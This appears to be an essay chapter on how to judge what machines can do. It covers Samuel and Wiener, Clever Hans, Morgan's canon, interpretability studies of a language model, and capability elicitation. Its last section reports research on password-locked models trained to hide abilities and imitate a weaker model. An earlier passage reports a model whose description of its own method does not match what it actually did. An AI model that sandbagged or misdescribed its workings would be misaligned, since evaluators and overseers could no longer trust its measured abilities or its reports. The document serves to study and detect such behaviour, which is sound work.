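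A simplified example shows how this is possible. Suppose the program scores each move by the pieces it gains and by the change in how freely its pieces can move. Move A gains one piece but loses three units of mobility, and move B gains one unit of mobility but no piece. If a piece is worth five units, A scores 2 and B scores 1, so the program plays A. If the program learns from its won and lost games to value a piece at only two units, A scores −1 and B still scores 1, so it plays B. The program's choice between A and B therefore depends on the games it has played as well as on the two quantities the programmer chose.

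The mathematician Norbert Wiener, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), used such programs to argue against the idea that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. Like Ashby, he argued that machines can go beyond some of their designers' limitations. He also warned that even if people can eventually understand anything a machine does, they may do so only after it has finished. For example, if someone programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity, unsold bottles may bankrupt the owner before he realises that he should have stopped it six months earlier.

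Samuel replied in *Science* that September. In the extracts on Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he writes that a machine "is not a genie" and that, apart from malfunctions, nothing comes out that has not been put in. He says any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer specified.

Samuel's claim that nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put in can be reconciled with his defeat by his own program if "put in" includes everything that follows from the rules and the games. But then the principle places no limit on the program's skill. Samuel was mainly denying that machines have a will of their own, and he was probably right about his program. Even without a will, though, the bottle factory in Wiener's example can ruin its owner by carrying out a badly chosen instruction faster than anybody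 checks it.

Wiener had made the argument from construction himself. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, recalls that in 1952 Wiener expected computers to remain severely limited because they were so much less complex than the brain. Wiener thought they would be unable to store and process information, which became their main use. Samuel also called Wiener's later fears "largely unjustified", but he was judging the machines of the previous twenty years, few of which learned anything while in use.

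### "It only predicts the next word"

Critics of language models often use a modern form of the argument:

1. A language model only gives a probability for each possible next token.
2. To do this, it needs to know only which words tend to follow which.
3. Therefore it cannot reason or plan.

The first premise describes the output correctly, although developers now also train models on other measures, such as whether the final answer is right. The second premise is doubtful, because the knowledge needed to continue a text depends on the text. After "4,817 + 2,396 =", the right continuation is 7,213. There are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, so a model that does well on a random selection of them can hardly have seen every answer and must be calculating in some way.

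A chess player writes down one move at a time, and the score sheet does not show how far ahead she was thinking. Similarly, a language model's tokens do not show how far ahead it plans, if it plans at all. Describing the model as something that "predicts the next word" therefore does not rule out planning.

Knowing how developers trained a model can still help us predict where it will go wrong. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Tom McCoy and colleagues reasoned that a system trained to predict text should do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks that don't depend on likelihood. They tested GPT-4 on a simple cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of the messages when the answer was a likely sequence of words, and 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one. A later OpenAI model, o1, did much better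 but still showed the same tendency. Knowing how the models were trained therefore helped predict which problems would be harder, but it was a poor guide to what models would never do.

### What a proof of inability needs

The argument from construction is valid if somebody proves a limit on the whole machine. A threshold unit, for example, is an artificial nerve cell that adds up its weighted inputs and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold. It provably cannot detect whether exactly one of two inputs is on.

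1. When both inputs are off, the total is 0 and the unit must stay off. So t cannot be negative.
2. When only one input is on, the unit must switch on. So a and b are each greater than t.
3. Then a + b is greater than 2t, and since t is not negative, it is also greater than t.
4. When both inputs are on, the total is a + b. The unit therefore switches on, but it should stay off.

No amount of training can make a single unit detect when exactly one of two inputs is on, because no suitable weights exist. A network of three units can do it. The first switches on if at least one input is on, the second if both are, and the third if the first is on and the second is off. The proof for a single unit therefore does not extend to networks of units.

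Similar results exist for the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in 2023 that, if a widely held assumption about computation is true, a transformer with limited numerical precision cannot solve systems of linear equations of every size in a single pass. They later showed that writing out enough intermediate steps removes this limit. A proof about what a language model can do therefore has to account for the model reading back the text it writes.

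Other limits, such as the halting problem, apply to every computer. Some people concluded from such results that machines are inferior to the human mind, but Turing pointed out that nobody had proved the mind free of such limits.

### From behaviour to understanding

The argument from behaviour runs the other way:

1. The system acts as if it understands.
2. Only a system that understands could act like that.
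3. Therefore it understands.

Everything depends on the second premise. The tortoise's mirror dance shows how easily an observer can accept it too soon.

In *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology*, Conwy Lloyd Morgan explained the difficulty with a story about a chronometer that tries to understand other clocks. It can watch their hands but cannot open the cases, so it has to explain them by its own works and assumes that every clock has a mainspring, even the kitchen clock, which runs on weights and a pendulum. People who interpret animals are in the same position, since the only mind they know directly is their own.

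Morgan's remedy was the rule, now called Morgan's canon, that we should not attribute an animal's action to a higher mental faculty if a lower one can explain it. Thomas (1998), in *Lloyd Morgan's Canon*, calls it perhaps the most misrepresented statement in comparative psychology. Many readers took it as a ban on attributing higher faculties to animals, but Morgan later added that the canon allows this where there is independent evidence that the animal has them.

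### Clever Hans

In 1904 a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic, read, identify musical notes and know the calendar. He answered by tapping his hoof. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, believed he had educated the horse. Hans also answered questions from other people, which made a simple trick unlikely.

In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes how he tested whether the horse Hans needed the questioner to know the answer. In one test, Pfungst pushed some balls to one side of a counting frame, and Hans had to tap their number. When the questioner knew the number, Hans was right all eight times. When the questioner had his back to the frame and did not know the number, Hans was wrong every time, and once tapped fourteen for seven balls. Across all the series of tests, Hans answered 90 to 100 per cent of questions correctly when the questioner knew the answer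 and at most 10 per cent when he did not.

Pfungst then put blinders on Hans to find out whether the horse had to see the questioner. Hans tried so hard to look round the blinders that Pfungst had to keep a separate count of trials in which it was unclear whether the horse had seen the questioner.

| Could Hans see the questioner? | Large blinders | Small blinders |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 89% correct (56 tests) | 82% correct (44 tests) |
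| Undecided | 18% correct (11 tests) | 72% correct (39 tests) |
| No | 6% correct (35 tests) | 24% correct (25 tests) |

The high scores in the top row show that Hans could still perform while wearing blinders, so discomfort could not explain his failures. The results with the small blinders show how a careless test can mislead. Von Osten counted the undecided cases as ones in which Hans could not see. By that count, Hans answered about 53 per cent of the questions correctly without seeing the questioner, and he would seem not to need his eyes.

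Pfungst found the signal by watching von Osten. The questioner bent forward slightly after asking a question, and Hans began to tap. When Hans reached the right number, the questioner's head jerked slightly upwards, and Hans stopped. Questioners made these movements unintentionally. Pfungst confirmed the explanation by showing that Hans failed when a questioner suppressed the movements, and that someone who made them deliberately could get any answer.

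Hans could not do arithmetic, but he could detect movements so small that people who did not know about them never noticed them, however closely they watched. Observers who credited him with a human skill overlooked this remarkable ability.

### How the canon can mislead

Morgan's canon always favours the lower explanation, so it will be wrong whenever an animal has the higher ability. Clever Hans seems to vindicate the canon, but a rule that stops people overestimating animals also makes them more likely to underestimate them. The primatologist Frans de Waal called this second mistake "anthropodenial", the refusal to see humanlike qualities in animals when they are there.

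The lower explanation is also not always the simpler one. Memorising the sums of all pairs of four-digit numbers takes 81 million entries, while the school method of addition takes a few rules, even though memorising may seem a lower faculty than calculating. If a system correctly adds thousands of randomly chosen pairs, calculation is the simpler explanation. The canon is most useful as advice to look for a simpler explanation and then test it, as Pfungst did.

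### Unfamiliar conditions

Pfungst changed what the horse could see and what the questioner knew. A related method is to test a system outside familiar conditions. When Pfungst asked Hans for the weekdays of various dates, Hans got four out of fourteen right. All four dates were close to the day of the test, and the horse's keeper, who was there, knew the answers. With more remote dates, Hans and the keeper both failed.

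Researchers can test a language model by giving it a familiar problem with new numbers, or a puzzle written after its training ended. If its score drops sharply, the model was probably relying on a cue that the familiar problems shared. A smaller drop is harder to interpret, since people also do better on familiar problems. A good test therefore changes the suspected cue while keeping the problem equally difficult.

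### Intervening inside

Changing the surroundings is sometimes not enough, as with some of Walter's two-element machines. But interventions can mislead too, as Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording showed in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers and game consoles. Engineers know exactly how it works, so the researchers could check their results.

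In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the behaviours of a simulated processor. They disabled each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and recorded which games would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Disabling any of the rest stopped only one or two games. Those transistors carry out small operations, such as part of an addition, that one game needs and another does not. A neuroscientist who interpreted the results as if they came from a brain might wrongly conclude that some transistors are responsible for Donkey Kong.

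Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although they had no direct role in producing it. The methods found real patterns, but nobody could have worked out from them how the processor runs a program. As with Thompson's tests on his circuit, disabling a part showed whether a behaviour needed it, but not what the part did. This supports Braitenberg's view that analysis is harder than invention, even for analysts with complete data.

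An intervention is much more informative if the researcher uses a specific theory to predict how the behaviour will change, not merely that it will stop. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tried this on the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They trained a second network to imitate the model's internal calculations using "features", patterns of activity that often correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas or words that rhyme. They traced how the features affected one another, then altered the corresponding activity in the original model.

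A language model correctly named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers found that features representing Texas were active inside the model between the question and the answer. If the model was first working out the state and then its capital, replacing the Texas features with California ones should change the answer to Sacramento, and it did. A memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not explain this.

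In another test, the model was writing the second line of a rhyming couplet. Features for "rabbit", the word that would end the line, were active before the model wrote the line's first word. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". This is direct evidence against the claim that a system producing one token at a time cannot plan ahead.

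### The model's own account

Lindsey and colleagues also compared what the model did with its own explanation. When it added 36 and 59, one set of features estimated the rough size of the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the method taught at school: adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

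The model had probably learned to explain addition from people's explanations and to do addition from practice in predicting the results. Nothing in its training required its explanation to match its method. The explanation is therefore another piece of behaviour, which may or may not be accurate, and asking a model what it can do does not replace testing it.

The study's second network imitates the first imperfectly, and the researchers reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples show that the model used these mechanisms in these cases, but it may well use others elsewhere.

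### Why a success counts for more than a failure

As with the robot that follows a wall, one demonstration is enough to show that a system can do something under the conditions of the test, provided that nobody supplied the answer, the system had not seen it before, and luck is a very unlikely explanation. For example, if a program finds a secret six-digit code on its first try, a random guess would have had only a one in a million chance of being right.

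A failure is much harder to interpret than a success. A model with a 1 per cent success rate on a task has about a 37 per cent chance of failing 100 times in a row. Yet that rate may be enough for somebody who can recognise a correct answer, since 300 attempts would give a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. The success rate might also be much higher with a different prompt or better tools than those used in the test.

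Elicitation, the effort to bring out a system's best performance, can greatly improve its results. Takeshi Kojima and colleagues showed in 2022 that adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" raised one model's score on a set of arithmetic problems from 17.7 to 78.7 per cent, without any change to its weights. The effect persists in newer models, as the gap between GPT-6 Astra's scores under two harnesses shows. In both cases, the lower score was far below what the model could do.

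### When to stop looking

If every failure might be due to poor elicitation, no result could ever show that a system lacks an ability. One could claim that a pocket calculator can write poetry and that nobody has found the right keys. A claim that no test can count against is useless to someone deciding whether a system is safe to release.

Elicitation can also supply the ability being tested. Von Osten and Hans could do arithmetic together only because von Osten knew how. If an evaluator's prompt contains the main idea of a proof, or the harness includes a program that solves the puzzle, a good score is mostly due to that help.

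Evaluators therefore ask whether people with certain skills, tools, time and money could get the system to do the task, rather than whether anyone could by any means. They can then search for ways to do it within those limits and report what they tried. METR's *Guidelines for capability elicitation* (2024) recommend examining the remaining failures and separating those that reflect a real lack of ability from "spurious" ones that a little more work would probably fix. For example, a model might find the flaw in a program but then type a command in the wrong format, which is a different problem from being unable to find the flaw. Evaluators can estimate the score without the spurious failures and add a safety margin for improvements that other people may find later.

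A conclusion about what a model can do also needs an expiry date, because methods of eliciting its abilities improve while its weights stay the same. Anthropic's safety policy of October 2024 required a new assessment after a large increase in training computation, or once six months' worth of improvements in elicitation had accumulated.

Evaluators can test whether their methods would find a hidden ability by hiding one on purpose. If they can't recover it, they have little reason to trust the same methods when they find no other abilities. Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues ran this kind of test in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a weaker model otherwise. Further training on a few good examples, without the password, was often enough to restore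 the full ability. This suggests that such training is a fairly thorough way to search for abilities, at least for those hidden in this way. Like the tests in which Hans wore blinders but could still see the questioner, the experiment shows that the method can detect an ability when it is present.
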